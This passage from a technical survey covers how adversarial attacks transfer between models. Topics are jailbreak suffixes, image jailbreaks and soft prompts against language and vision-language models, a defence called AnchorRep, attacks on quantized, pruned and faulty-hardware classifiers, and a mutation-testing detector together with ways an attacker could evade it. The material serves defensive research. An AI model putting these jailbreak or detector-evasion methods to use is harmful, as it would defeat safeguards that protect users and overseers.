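Here tr(K₁K₂) is the sum of the products of the two tables' matching entries, so CKA is the cosine between the tables. It equals 1 if the prompts have the same pattern of similarities in both models, even if the models' activations are quite different.

Within families, transfer rates rose with CKA similarity, with a rank correlation of 0.91. The researchers had left out Hermes-2 because attacks transferred well from it to its relatives but poorly in the other direction, and including it lowered the correlation to 0.78. Between families, the correlation was −0.34, so more similar models tended to have slightly less transfer. Similarity is therefore not a general predictor of transfer, even if it helps to rank close relatives.

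The AnchorRep defence trains a small add-on to a model's weights. The main term in its loss lowers the CKA between the model's activations on harmful prompts and those of a second, frozen model, called the anchor. Other terms push the model towards refusing harmful prompts and keep its activations and answers on harmless prompts close to what they were before training. Training uses 30 harmful prompts and no adversarial suffixes.

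On Mistral-7B, the success rate of 2,000 attacks from 20 source models fell from about 36% before training to 1.1% afterwards. Wertheizer and colleagues also report rates of 1.1% or less on four other models, but these had little room to improve. When the researchers checked those models' answers by hand, their rates were between 1% and 3% before training and below 1% afterwards. The evidence for the method therefore comes mostly from Mistral.

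Whether reducing similarity stops the attacks is less clear. In one test on Mistral, the researchers removed the CKA term and kept the others. No transferred attack succeeded, although the CKA on harmful prompts was 0.58, compared with 0.28 for the full method. But refusals of harmless prompts that look suspicious rose by 32 percentage points, compared with 4 under the full method. In the full method, the CKA term therefore seems to matter more for keeping the model usable than for blocking transfer. The CKA term alone could block most attacks, but at the necessary strength it made ordinary answers incoherent.

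Some of the defended models' answers appeared to comply but were unusable, such as instructions involving an invented device. The researchers counted these as failed attacks. Attacks optimised directly on the defended models still worked in some cases, especially those that altered the models' internal vectors instead of choosing real tokens, which succeeded 40% to 88% of the time on the two largest models.

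### Jailbreaks in images

A vision-language model takes an image and text as input and answers in text. In the common design, a vision network turns the image into a list of vectors, a small network called a connector translates these vectors into a form that a language model can use, and the language model writes the answer. An attacker can change the image's pixels in tiny steps, as in attacks on image classifiers, which gives some reason to expect jailbreaks in images to transfer as readily as those attacks do.

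Schaeffer, Valentine and colleagues (2024), in *Failures to Find Transferable Image Jailbreaks Between Vision-Language Models*, tested whether image jailbreaks transfer between more than 40 open models, 18 of which they built themselves. They optimised each image to make a model give harmful answers to many different requests, with no limit on how much the pixels could change. Another model, Claude 3 Opus, scored how much the answers would help someone do harm.

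Every adversarial image worked on the model it was optimised on, but images optimised on a single model had little or no effect on others, even those with the same vision network or language model. Optimising one image on eight models at once was about as quick as optimising it on one. The resulting image worked on all eight but did not transfer to models outside the group.

The researchers then tried pairs of models that were almost identical:

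| Difference between source and target | Result on the target |
|---|---|
| Same starting weights, but the target had extra training data | Harmfulness score rose from about 15% to 40–60% |
| Same model after more passes through the same data | Partial transfer, which faded with further training |
| Same starting parts, but the target's connector was first trained alone | No transfer |

The score on the source model was about 87.5%. In the second case, the researchers made the image on a model that had gone through its training data once. After three passes, the model scored about 40% with the image, close to the 30% it scored without an attack. So an image jailbreak can fail even on a later version of the same model, while Starling remained vulnerable to suffixes made on its parent.

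Optimising the attack on eight models very similar to the target brought the target's score near the maximum, except when the target's connector had first been trained alone. As with image classifiers, using several source models helped the attacker avoid overfitting to one, but here the sources had to be very similar to the target.

Some other researchers have reported that image jailbreaks transfer. Schaeffer and colleagues examined one such study, by Niu and colleagues, which counted an attack as successful if the answer did not begin with a stock refusal, so even nonsense could count as a success. When Schaeffer and colleagues gave the target model one of the study's example requests without an image, it produced almost the same harmful answer.

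They suggest that images may transfer badly because a search has so many to choose from. There are roughly 10^100 possible suffixes of 20 tokens, but about 10^1,900,000 possible images of the size they used, so a search can find an image that exploits the details of one particular model. This can't be the whole explanation, since attacks on image classifiers also have a huge number of pixels to work with and often transfer. However, those attacks have to stay close to an ordinary photograph, and these images did not have to.

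### Attacks on internal representations

Gupta and colleagues offer a different explanation, which they also apply to the hidden-layer attacks that rarely transferred between their copies of ResNet18. Suppose a model computes f(x) = w · φ(x), where φ(x) is its internal representation of the input x. A second model uses different coordinates for this representation, Q⁻¹φ(x), and computes its output with the weights Qᵀw. The two changes cancel out, so any attack on the input affects both models equally.

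By contrast, an attack that adds a vector δ to the internal representation changes the first model's output by w · δ but the second model's by w · (Qδ). For example, if w and δ are both (1, 0) and Q is a rotation by 90 degrees, the first output changes by 1 and the second doesn't change.

Gupta and colleagues tested this idea on language models with soft prompts, which are lists of vectors that an attacker inserts where the vectors for real tokens would normally go. Soft prompts that jailbroke one model almost never worked on independently developed models, even when the vectors had the right length. The attack also worked inconsistently on the source models, which weakens this conclusion.

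But soft prompts did transfer between fine-tuned versions of one model. The researchers fine-tuned Llama3-3B on three datasets and saved four checkpoints from each run, for 13 models including the original. Many attacks worked as well on the other versions as on the one they were developed on. Fine-tuning for up to 800 steps left the internal coordinates nearly unchanged. The average cosine similarity between two versions' activations for the same text was above 0.9, compared with less than 0.05 for independent models.

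CKA was a poorer guide, because it was above 0.99 for the fine-tuned versions but also reached 0.99 for some pairs of independent models. CKA ignores rotations, since rotating every activation in the same way leaves the similarities between prompts unchanged. Two models can therefore have a CKA near 1 and still not share internal attacks.

Gupta and colleagues argue that an image given to a vision-language model behaves more like a change to the language model's internal state than like ordinary input, because each connector converts images into vectors for the language model in its own way. They optimised text suffixes on two models at a time from a set of 16 and tried them on the other 14. Success rates ranged from 0% to 100% and tended to be higher when the models shared a language model. When they skipped the connector and optimised the vectors directly, the attacks also transferred.

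These results suggest that the connector is the obstacle, which fits the failure that Schaeffer and colleagues saw when only the connector's training differed. The mathematical argument alone does not predict this. Pixels are an input to these models just as text is, so if two models gave the same answer to every image, image jailbreaks would transfer perfectly between them, whatever their connectors did. The models must therefore respond differently to these artificial images, even if they agree on ordinary photographs.

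## Adversarial inputs on altered or faulty copies

Companies often alter a trained image classifier before putting it on a phone, a camera or a microcontroller. They may store its weights with fewer bits, remove some of the weights, or train the network a little further, and the chip that runs it may add errors. Although the altered copy stays close to the original, experiments on compressed networks have given contradictory results about how easily adversarial examples carry over, according to *Relationship between Model Compression and Adversarial Robustness* (2023), a review. Much of the disagreement arises because attacks differ in how far they push an image past the decision boundary.

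Suppose the original network gives an altered image a wrong label. Let g be the gap between that label's score and the next-highest score. Changing the weights changes the gap. If the change is random and roughly normally distributed, with mean 0 and standard deviation s, then

Pr[label changes] ≈ Φ(−g/s)

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard normal distribution below z. For an image exactly on the boundary, g is 0 and half of the altered copies change the label. The share is 16% when g equals s, and 2% when g is twice s.

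An adversarial input that fools a linear model may or may not fool a copy with rounded weights. Suppose a model with weights (3.1, 3.9) answers correctly if its score is positive. It gives the input (0.2, 0.4) a score of 2.18, and a copy with weights rounded to (3, 4) gives it 2.20. Subtracting 0.312 from both input values makes only the original's score negative, so the copy still answers correctly, while subtracting 0.32 fools both.

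### Fewer bits per weight

Quantization restricts each weight to a fixed set of values, of which an 8-bit number allows 256. Usually it also rounds the inputs and the numbers passing between layers. Costa and Pinto (2024), in *David and Goliath*, attacked a small 32-bit classifier for CIFAR-10, then ran the same altered images on 16-bit and 8-bit versions of it. These are the accuracies:

| Attack on the 32-bit original | Average perturbation length | 32-bit | 16-bit | 8-bit |
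|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 88.3% | 88.2% | 87.5% |
| DeepFool | 0.08 | 6.6% | 46.1% | 78.4% |
| Carlini–Wagner, minimising length | 0.08 | 0.0% | 34.2% | 75.7% |
| AutoAttack | 0.17 | 7.1% | 8.0% | 9.8% |
| Carlini–Wagner, minimising the largest change | 0.26 | 0.0% | 0.3% | 5.6% |

AutoAttack combines several strong attacks. DeepFool stops just past the decision boundary, and the 16-bit copy correctly classified about half of the images that DeepFool had caused the original model to misclassify, as the formula predicts for g near 0. Attacks with larger perturbations worked almost as well on the copy as on the original.

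The 8-bit copy recovered nearly nine tenths of the DeepFool images, more than small random shifts of the boundary can explain. Rounding the images themselves probably explains the rest. DeepFool changed each colour value by about 0.001 on average, on a scale from 0 to 1. That is roughly a quarter of the step between neighbouring 8-bit values, so rounding would erase most of the perturbation. AutoAttack's average change was about three quarters of a step, which would tend to round up to a full step. Ravikumar and colleagues also found that transfer became very low when they cut the input to one or two bits.

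Costa and Pinto give misaligned gradients as a second cause. They follow *Impact of Low-bitwidth Quantization on the Adversarial Robustness for Embedded Neural Networks* (Bernhard, Moellic and Dutertre, 2019), which found very poor transfer between full-precision networks and networks trained with few bits. For CIFAR-10, Costa and Pinto measured a cosine of 0.00 between the gradients of the 32-bit and 16-bit versions. This is hard to believe, because PGD lowered the accuracy of both versions equally at every budget they tried. Real misalignment is more plausible in Bernhard and colleagues' networks, because those were trained separately at low precision.

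Hao, Awatramani and colleagues (2022), in *A Tale of Two Models*, tested the opposite direction, from altered copies to the originals. They quantized three ImageNet classifiers to 8 bits, trained the copies for two more epochs, and attacked them using PGD with a budget of 8/255. The attacks fooled the copies 98% to 99% of the time. The original still answered correctly in 30% to 51% of cases, so about half to two thirds of the successful attacks carried over to it. The extra training probably explains some of the failures to carry over, since it moved the weights further than rounding alone would.

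An attacker who knows both versions can prevent transfer almost completely. Hao and colleagues searched for the perturbation that maximises

p_original(y) − c · p_copy(y)

where p is the probability each network gives the correct label y, and c sets the balance between the two aims. With c = 1 and the same budget, 92% to 97% of the images fooled the quantized copy while the original still classified them correctly. In one example, the copy labelled a pineapple a "cairn" with 79% confidence, and the original labelled it "pineapple" with 76%. A company that investigates complaints by running suspicious images on the original would see nothing wrong. High confidence on one copy is therefore no guarantee of transfer if the attacker has deliberately looked for the places where the copies differ.

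Low-precision networks can also be good sources of adversarial inputs. In *Quantization Aware Attack* (2023), attacks made on a ResNet-34 with very few bits per weight worked better on networks of unknown architecture and precision. Precision hardly matters for visible patches, which cover part of the picture and aren't limited to small pixel changes. *Exploring the Robustness and Transferability of Patch-Based Adversarial Attacks* (2024) reports that a patch made on a ResNet-20 fooled a ResNet-56 in 84% of cases at 32 bits and 75% at 2 bits. *Breaking the Limits of Quantization-Aware Defenses* (2025) finds that patches stay effective on transformer-based classifiers quantized after training.

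### Pruned and fine-tuned copies

Pruning removes weights or whole units that contribute little. *Robustness and Transferability of Universal Attacks on Compressed Models* (Matachana, Co et al., 2020) compared pruning after training with pruning during training in ResNet-18 networks for CIFAR-10. The attacks were universal perturbations, each added unchanged to every image, with a budget of 10/255.

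Researchers made pruned copies of a trained network by removing the 30% of units in one block that were least active on ordinary images, then fine-tuning. Universal perturbations made on these copies harmed the full network as much as its own did, and perturbations made on the full network had about the same effect on the copies. Universal perturbations evidently work through units that the network uses all the time, so removing the least active ones makes little difference.

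Pruning during training repeatedly set the weakest 10% of filters to zero and let training change them again. Perturbations from the resulting network were only about half as harmful to the full network, and perturbations from all the other networks worked noticeably less well on it. It was also much less accurate, at 79.5% compared with 94.0% for the full network. In effect, pruning during training had produced a separately trained network that relied on different features.

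Heavier pruning after training can reduce transfer too. Hao and colleagues pruned their ImageNet classifiers until the files were a third of their original size, then fine-tuned them. PGD inputs made on these copies fooled the copies 100% of the time, but they fooled the originals much less often than inputs made on the quantized copies had. Pruning also changed more answers on ordinary images, with one version right and the other wrong on 17% to 34% of them, compared with 6% to 8% for quantization. Counting such disagreements is a simple way to estimate how much a copy differs from the original before running an attack.

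Researchers seem to have studied fine-tuning of image classifiers mostly in combination with other changes. Hao and colleagues found that training their quantized copies for more than two epochs did not improve accuracy but made the copies' answers diverge further from the original's. They also simulated an attacker who had the quantized copy but not the original, and who built a stand-in for the original by fine-tuning a full-precision network on the copy's answers to about 12,800 images. The stand-in reproduced enough of the small differences between the original and the copy that perturbations designed to fool the copy but not the stand-in also fooled the copy but not the original for 71% to 96% of images.

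These results don't give a transfer rate, in either direction, between a model and a copy that has simply been fine-tuned on new data. The boundary argument suggests that the rate depends on how long the fine-tuning lasts and how far past the boundary the attack pushes the input, as with the earlier checkpoint that Waseda and colleagues tested.

### Chips with their own faults

Approximate hardware saves energy by using simplified arithmetic circuits that get some products slightly wrong. If the errors are the same every time, the hardware runs a fixed, altered copy of the network, much as rounding produces one. Analog hardware adds errors that differ from chip to chip. In a resistive-memory chip, the input arrives as voltages, each weight is the difference between the conductances of two memory cells, and the currents through the cells add up to the layer's output. A cell that sticks at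 its lowest or highest conductance usually changes its weight, but sticking at the lowest does no harm if the cell was already close to it.

In *Fault-Aware Adversary Attack Analyses and Enhancement for RRAM-Based Neuromorphic Accelerator*, Shang, Jung and colleagues (2022) simulated an attacker who has measured the faults on one such chip. The chip ran a small convolutional network for MNIST that had been through adversarial training. The attack began with PGD images that could change each pixel by up to 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1. It then calculated, for every pixel,

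gradient on the faulty network − gradient on the intact network

and altered the pixel where the difference was largest. It repeated this for up to 10 of the 784 pixels, with no limit on the size of these extra changes.

The faults barely affected accuracy on ordinary digits and did not clearly make the plain PGD images more effective. The extra pixels lowered accuracy to 60.5% when the faulty weights were stuck at extreme values, and to below 50% when every cell's conductance varied slightly. Small variations are also harder for the chip's owner to find, because finding them requires comparing each cell with its intended value. A revised attack spread smaller changes over 20 pixels, tried several limits on their size, and reduced accuracy to 40.6% with stuck weights.

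It is unclear how much of this damage comes from knowing the faults. The plain PGD images had no extra pixels, and ten unrestricted pixels chosen on the intact network might also have done considerable harm. A comparison with that attack would separate the effect of knowing the faults from the effect of adding the pixels.

Shang and colleagues did not try their images on a second chip, but they ran two tests in which the attacker had imperfect knowledge of the faults. In one, the attacker assumed that every faulty weight was at its extreme value, although the chip stored each weight in two cells and its faults had more varied effects. In the other, every layer had faults, but the attacker knew those in only some layers. The attack was weaker in both tests. On a chip with different faults, the extra pixels would probably lose most of the advantage that came from the first chip, while the PGD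 part of the image should work about as well as before.

Still, faults on different chips may be partly related. Shang and colleagues explain that heat makes faults more likely near the centre of stacked memory arrays. An attacker could simulate many chips with that pattern and optimise one image over all of them, but the image would need to be tested on real chips.

### Detecting attacks with random faults

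If adversarial images tend to lie near the decision boundary, random faults in the model should change their labels more often than those of normal images. Wang, Dong and colleagues (2018) built a detector based on this idea in *Adversarial Sample Detection for Deep Neural Network through Model Mutation Testing*. They used LeNet, a small convolutional network, for MNIST and GoogLeNet for CIFAR-10, and made sets of 500 faulty copies, or mutants, of each.

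They had four ways of making a mutant: replacing some weights with random values typical of their layer, shuffling the weights of some units, swapping units within a layer, or multiplying all of a unit's weights by −1. They kept only mutants with at least 90% of the original's accuracy. An input's label change rate is the share of mutants that give it a different label from the original network's. These are average rates for 1,000 inputs of most kinds:

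| Input | MNIST, 5% of units inverted | CIFAR-10, 0.5% of units inverted | CIFAR-10, 0.5% of weights randomised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal, correctly labelled | 3.9% | 5.1% | 2.9% |
| Normal, mislabelled | 32.5% | 32.2% | 25.3% |
| FGSM | 54.5% | 27.9% | 20.7% |
| FGSM made on a substitute network | 54.0% | 21.7% | 13.8% |
| Carlini–Wagner | 27.7% | 34.0% | 26.6% |
| JSMA, which changes few pixels | 59.1% | 47.8% | 41.7% |
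| DeepFool | 50.3% | 47.7% | 45.8% |

In the same experiment, CIFAR-10 images attacked using FGSM with a perturbation budget of 0.03 (about 8/255) kept their wrong label on 79% of the faulty copies with randomised weights. The untargeted transfer rate must be at least that high, because some of the changed labels were also wrong. The experiment did not test attacks made on a mutant and run on the intact network. The nearest evidence for these is Gubri and colleagues' finding that noise in the source model's weights helps attacks transfer.

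Wang, Dong and colleagues attribute the difference between normal and adversarial images to distance from the decision boundary. This fits the CIFAR-10 results well, where DeepFool images have rates near 50% and FGSM images, which use the whole budget, have lower ones. The order is different on MNIST, where FGSM took a very large step of 0.35 but its images were still about twice as sensitive as those of the Carlini–Wagner attack, which tries to keep the change small. So the number of pixels changed, or the distance moved, is only a rough guide to g/s. A big step can leave an image in a region where the network's scores are close together or depend heavily on a few weights.

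The detector runs an input on one mutant after another until the evidence is strong enough. It sets a threshold h slightly above the average label change rate of normal inputs, and compares a rate just below the threshold, p₁ = h − δ, with one just above, p₀ = h + δ. After n mutants, z of which changed the label, it calculates

ratio = p₁^z (1 − p₁)^(n−z) / ( p₀^z (1 − p₀)^(n−z) )

A low ratio is evidence for the higher rate. With both permitted error rates set to 5%, the detector flags the input as adversarial when the ratio falls to 0.053 and accepts it as normal when the ratio reaches 19. For the mutants in the middle column of the table, h is about 6% and δ is a tenth of that, so each changed label multiplies the ratio by 0.82 and each unchanged one by 1.013. The detector therefore flags an input after 15 changed labels in a row, but accepts one only after 233 unchanged labels in a row.

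With inverted units, the detector caught 96.4% of adversarial inputs on MNIST and 90.6% on CIFAR-10, using an average of 74 and 86 mutants respectively. These figures count naturally mislabelled images as adversarial. The detector also flagged about 10% of normal MNIST images and 26% of normal CIFAR-10 images. If one in a hundred CIFAR-10 images were adversarial, only about 3% of the alarms would be correct. Raising the threshold reduces false alarms but misses more attacks.

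### Getting past the detector

The detector works only if adversarial images change label more easily than normal ones, and an attacker can prevent this by pushing the image further. Under the simple model, a label change rate below 6% requires a gap g of about 1.6 times s. The attacker can add that margin to the objective, as in the high-margin Carlini–Wagner attacks that usually carried over between separately trained copies. Mutants are much closer to the original than a retrained network is, so adversarial images that keep their label on a retrained network should nearly always keep it on mutants too.

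An attacker who knows about the detector could go further and optimise the image over a set of home-made mutants, much as Ghost Networks does. Wang, Dong and colleagues tested neither approach, so this remains a prediction. It should hold whenever the attacker can change the image enough to gain the extra margin. If the limit on changes is tight, or the network was trained to resist attacks, the attacker might find only fragile images, and the detector would be more useful.

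Tests for hardware faults can also use images whose labels change easily, because a damaged network may label them differently from an intact one.

### Protection or hidden gradients?

An adversarial attack can fail because no image within the perturbation budget fools the network, or because many do but the attacker's search can't find them. Security researchers call the second case gradient masking. Lower attack success therefore doesn't by itself show that a network is robust. Bhattacharjee and Panda, in an earlier study cited by Shang and colleagues, found that the imperfections of resistive-memory hardware lowered attack success and concluded that such hardware is inherently robust. Other researchers have described quantized networks in similar terms.

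Quantization easily causes gradient masking because it turns a smooth function into a step function. Between steps, a small change to the image doesn't change the output, so the estimated gradient is zero and the search has no direction to follow. When Costa and Pinto estimated gradients from small changes like these for their CIFAR-10 classifier, 70% of the gradient entries were zero at 32 bits and 88% at 8 bits.

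Transferred attacks can tell the two cases apart. If images made on the smooth original fool the quantized copy more often than a direct attack does, the direct search was the weak point. Costa and Pinto compared two attacks that use only the network's confidence scores:

| Attack | Accuracy of 8-bit copy, attacked directly | Accuracy of 8-bit copy, images from the 32-bit original |
|---|---|---|
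| Square attack, limited change per pixel | 82.3% | 29.9% |
| ZOO, which estimates gradients | 87.5% | 39.6% |

The ZOO attack had no effect when run directly on the 8-bit copy. Matachana and colleagues saw a similar but weaker pattern on CIFAR-10. Universal perturbations made on networks with 2 to 4 bits per weight caused error rates of 54% to 63% on those networks, while perturbations made on the full-precision network caused error rates of at least 67%.

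Costa and Pinto argue that quantization gives some real protection by moving the decision boundary further from ordinary images, but their own transfer results undermine this. Their evidence is that an attack using only labels needed perturbations with an average length of 1.38 to fool the 8-bit copy, compared with 0.19 for the original. However, AutoAttack perturbations with an average length of 0.17 reduced the 8-bit copy to 9.8% accuracy, so the label-only attack had missed much closer images that worked.

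More recent tests on 8-bit hardware gave similar results. In *Breaking TinyML*, Huckelberry, Garavagno and colleagues (2026) trained a full-precision substitute on the labels that a quantized classifier gave to 50,000 images. They used the substitute to make adversarial images with a perturbation budget of 8/255, then tested them on the target. PGD images lowered the 8-bit classifier's accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 85.3% to 38.0%, and that of a full-precision version from 84.8% to 40.2%. The attack worked about equally well on both versions, although Huckelberry and colleagues call it specific to quantized hardware. Quantization had weakened the direct attacks they compared it with, and some of those had smaller budgets.

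Noise that changes on every run is a slightly different defence, because the attacker can't copy one fixed set of errors. It makes each gradient estimate less reliable and can restore the correct label when an adversarial image is barely past the decision boundary. An attacker can average the gradient over many runs and push the image further past the boundary, so that the noise is unlikely to change the label back. Stronger noise means the image has to be pushed further, but it also causes more mistakes on ordinary images.

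Matachana and colleagues suggest giving different devices differently compressed versions of a network, so that no single universal perturbation works on all of them. This protects the devices if the versions have learned different features. On SVHN, a dataset of photographed house numbers, pruning during training reduced transfer from the other networks and lowered accuracy only from 97.3% to 96.8%.

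## Test inputs for hardware faults: from adversarial examples to inputs near the boundary

Chips can develop faults after they leave the factory, so the car industry's safety standard, ISO 26262, requires devices to detect hardware faults while in use (Ruospo, Gavarini and colleagues, 2023, *Image Test Libraries for the on-line self-test of functional units in GPUs*). Built-in test circuits make a chip more expensive, and ordinary test programs take running time from the network. Checking the computation after every answer is another option, but it adds considerable overhead (Turco, Bellarmino and colleagues, 2025, *DOC*).

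A method with less overhead is to occasionally give the network a test image between normal inputs and compare the output with a stored correct one. The weights stay in memory during the test. An earlier method instead loaded special test networks, more than 6,000 for the arithmetic units alone, so it could run only at startup or reset.

Ruospo and colleagues built test images for the multipliers in a graphics processor. They used standard chip-testing software to find pixel values that would expose a stuck line when multiplied by the network's first-layer weights. They then placed each value in the image where the processor would send it to the right multiplier. Six images for a ResNet-20 exposed about 95% of the stuck-at faults in the multipliers.

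### What the tester compares

A tester can compare outputs at several points in the network. Ruospo and colleagues compare the output of the first layer, before later layers can hide a fault's effect. This comparison requires access to intermediate results and can't reveal a fault that affects only later layers.

Comparing the final confidence scores covers the whole computation. If the intact network gives an image a 62% probability of being a cat and the faulty copy gives it 55%, the label is still "cat" but the score has dropped by seven percentage points. The tester must choose how large a change to flag. A low threshold catches more faults but also flags small, harmless deviations.

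Comparing only the top label requires the least information, and any change in it is clearly a change in the network's answer.

### Adversarial examples as test images

The earliest test images for hardware faults that Porsia and colleagues found come from RRAMedy, a system for resistive-memory chips that Wen Li and colleagues presented in 2019. RRAMedy generates them with FGSM, a one-step adversarial attack. Wen Li and colleagues expected the images to be particularly sensitive to weight changes because the attack follows the gradient of the loss. Moussa (2023) gives the formula for FGSM in a talk on test generation.

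They tested this on a three-layer network and LeNet-5, both for MNIST, and on a small convolutional network for CIFAR-10. They made 100 faulty copies of each network by injecting faults at random. The rate of permanent faults, such as stuck cells, was 0.05% for the two MNIST networks and 0.02% for the CIFAR-10 network. For soft faults, which alter a stored value without breaking the cell, the rates were 1% and 0.04%. With a 3% change in confidence as the criterion, the adversarial images detected 100% of the faulty copies for LeNet-5 and 99% for each of the other two networks.

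These results show that adversarial images can detect faults, but they don't fully explain why. FGSM follows the gradient with respect to the pixels, not the weights. A fault test needs an image whose scores depend strongly on the weights, or one whose label is easy to change. FGSM may produce such an image, but it doesn't optimize for either property.

### Images with nearly equal scores

In 2020, Liu, Liu and colleagues, in *Monitoring the Health of Emerging Neural Network Accelerators with Cost-effective Concurrent Test*, compared adversarial images with images that the intact network finds hard to decide. They used LeNet-5 for MNIST and ConvNet-7, a seven-layer network for CIFAR-10. Their main fault model imitates imprecise programming of resistive cells, which changes every weight w to

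w′ = w · e^u, with u drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation σ

At σ = 0.3, about two thirds of the weights are between 0.74 and 1.35 times their intended value. No weight changes sign. The researchers made 100 faulty copies at each level of σ, which gave 1,000 copies of LeNet-5 (σ from 0.05 to 0.5) and 600 of ConvNet-7 (σ from 0.05 to 0.3). LeNet-5's accuracy fell from 99.04% to 99.01% at σ = 0.05 and to 86.6% at σ = 0.5. ConvNet-7's fell from 81.6% to 66.6% at σ = 0.3.

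To find undecided images, Liu and colleagues looked at the raw scores z₁ to zₙ that the network gives the n labels before it converts them to probabilities. They ranked the images in the dataset by the spread of these scores,

spread(x) = √( (1/n) · Σᵢ (zᵢ − z̄)² )

where z̄ is the average score, and kept the 50 images with the smallest spread. An image with a small spread is close to a tie between all the labels, not just the top two. The alternative would be to find images for each pair of labels separately, but ten labels form 45 pairs, so the test set would be much larger.

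Real images are never perfectly balanced, so Liu and colleagues also made artificial ones. They started from random noise and adjusted the pixels by gradient descent to minimise

−α · (1/n) · Σᵢ log pᵢ(x; θ) − (1 − α) · log p_t(x; θ′)

where pᵢ is the probability of label i, θ is the intact set of weights, θ′ is a faulty set and t is a label chosen in advance. The first term is smallest when the intact network gives every label the same probability. The second is smallest when the faulty network is certain of label t. With ten labels and α = 0.5, the value they used, a perfect pattern would have a loss of about 1.15. The finished patterns look like noise to people.

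Liu and colleagues gave each method 50 images. These are their average detection rates over all levels of σ:

| Change that counts as detection | LeNet-5, adversarial | LeNet-5, near-boundary | ConvNet-7, adversarial | ConvNet-7, near-boundary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top label | 19.2% | 56.8% | 13.7% | 67.2% |
| Top score, by more than 5% | 94.5% | 100% | 91.3% | 100% |
| Top score, by more than 10% | 77.1% | 100% | 58.4% | 96.7% |
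| All scores, by more than 3% on average | 71.6% | 100% | 34.7% | 100% |
| All scores, by more than 5% on average | 49.7% | 94.8% | 8.1% | 94.7% |

The near-boundary images did better on every criterion in the table. The artificial patterns scored between the adversarial and near-boundary images on the two criteria that apply to them, with 84.4% and 71.9% on LeNet-5 and 91.7% and 74% on ConvNet-7. Adversarial and near-boundary images both reached 100% when any change in the top five labels counted, because weight errors easily reorder the lower-ranked labels.

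Liu and colleagues attribute the weakness of adversarial images to the design of FGSM, which changes the intact network's answer but does not ensure that a faulty network will answer differently from the intact one. They suggest that the attack helps when it happens to bring the network's output probabilities closer together, for example by turning 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1 into 0.3, 0.4 and 0.3. The mutant experiments by Wang, Dong and colleagues support this, since DeepFool images changed label much more often than FGSM images on CIFAR-10. An attack that stops just past the boundary, such as DeepFool, would therefore probably have been a stronger competitor.

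Analog chips always deviate slightly from their intended weights, so a test can be too sensitive: an owner may not want an alarm for errors that lower LeNet-5's accuracy by only 0.03 percentage points. The scores for the near-boundary images changed a lot under such mild errors, but relatively little more as the damage became serious. The scores for the artificial patterns followed the loss of accuracy more closely. Stable results also required only ten artificial patterns, compared with 50 near-boundary images or at least 150 adversarial ones. The artificial patterns are therefore better for deciding when a chip needs repair, even though they detected fewer faulty copies.

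Ahmed and Tahoori (2023), in *One-Shot Online Testing of Deep Neural Networks Based on Distribution Shift Detection*, reduced the test to a single image. They optimise the image so that the intact network's scores follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, then measure how far a chip's scores depart from that distribution. With 1,000 labels, raw scores with this distribution would give even the top label a probability of only about 1% or 2%, so no label clearly wins. According to Porsia and colleagues, the method rarely detected fewer than 99% of faulty cases in tests with 1,000 simulated devices per network.

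### Why adversarial images scored 99% in one study and 19% in another

The detection criterion accounts for most of the difference between RRAMedy's results and those of Liu and colleagues. RRAMedy reported 99% to 100% detection when counting a 3% change in confidence, while Liu and colleagues reported 19.2% and 13.7% when counting changes in the top label. When Liu and colleagues instead counted a 5% change in the top score, their adversarial images detected more than 90% of the faulty copies of both networks.

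Averaging the change over all the scores makes a threshold much harder to reach. Suppose a copy's top label loses 20 percentage points of probability and the other nine labels gain 20 points between them. The changes add up to 40 points, but their average over the ten labels is only 4. The copy therefore exceeds the 10% threshold for the top score but not the 5% threshold for the average.

The faults also differed. RRAMedy's permanent faults affected a small share of the cells but could change each one drastically, while Liu and colleagues changed every weight, sometimes by very little. One set of faulty copies may therefore have been harder to detect than the other, even under the same criterion.

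The label figures may also be the average share of images whose label changed, although Liu and colleagues define the detection rate as the share of faulty copies detected. A sixth of the ConvNet-7 copies (16.7%) had σ = 0.3, and these mislabelled about 15 more images per hundred than the intact network. Among 50 ordinary images, at least seven labels should therefore change on average. If one changed label were enough for detection, ordinary images would catch nearly all of these copies, and the detection rate would be close to 16.7% or higher. The reported rate is 13.7%, so it is more likely to be the average share of changed labels.

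On that reading, 50 adversarial images would still expose most badly damaged copies, because a tester needs only one label to change, but far fewer near-boundary images would be enough. That reading would also fit the near-boundary images' rates of 57% and 67%. Small random errors change the label of an image balanced between two labels half of the time. If n labels are exactly tied and equally likely to score highest after the error, the label changes with probability 1 − 1/n, which is 90% for ten labels. Real images with close but unequal scores should fall below that.

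### Why a near-tie reveals many faults

Under the earlier approximation for altered copies, Pr[label changes] ≈ Φ(−g/s), a tester can make an image more likely to reveal a fault by reducing g, the gap between the top two scores, or by increasing s, the typical amount by which a fault changes that gap. Reducing g requires only the intact network, but increasing s for a particular fault requires knowing which weights the fault changes and how.

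In a linear model, two inputs close to the boundary can detect faults in opposite directions. Suppose the model has weights (3, 4) and answers "yes" if its score is positive. Input A, (0.81, −0.6), scores 0.03, and input B, (0.79, −0.6), scores −0.03. An ordinary input, (1, 1), scores 7.

| Fault | Score of A | Score of B | Score of (1, 1) | Label that changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First weight rises by 0.1 | 0.111 | 0.049 | 7.1 | B |
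| First weight falls by 0.1 | −0.051 | −0.109 | 6.9 | A |
| Second weight rises by 0.1 | −0.030 | −0.090 | 7.1 | A |
| Second weight falls by 0.1 | 0.090 | 0.030 | 6.9 | B |

Together, A and B detect all four faults, although neither was designed for any of them. The ordinary input detects none. The faults move the boundary in different directions, but A and B lie very close to it on opposite sides, so a small shift either way changes the classification of one of them.

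Adversarial examples and inputs near the boundary both miss some faults. If each weight grows by 10%, the model gives every possible input the same label as before, so no test that compares labels can detect the change. In a deep network, a test image also can't reveal a fault in a weight that isn't used to classify it, however close the image is to the boundary.

### Reaching every weight

Many units in a network output zero for any given image, so the weights that carry their outputs to the next layer have no effect on the answer. In *On Functional Test Generation for Deep Neural Network IPs*, Luo, Li and colleagues (2019) therefore measure which weights and other parameters affect the output for a given image. In their scenario, a company sells a network without revealing its weights and supplies test images with their correct outputs, so that the buyer can check that nobody has tampered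 with the network.

For a network with output F, the coverage of one image x is

VC(x) = #{θᵢ : ∂F(x)/∂θᵢ ≠ 0} / #{θᵢ}

Coverage is the share of parameters for which a small change would affect the output. For a set of images, each parameter counts once if at least one image exercises it. For units whose gradient gets close to zero without reaching it, Luo and colleagues count only gradients above a small threshold.

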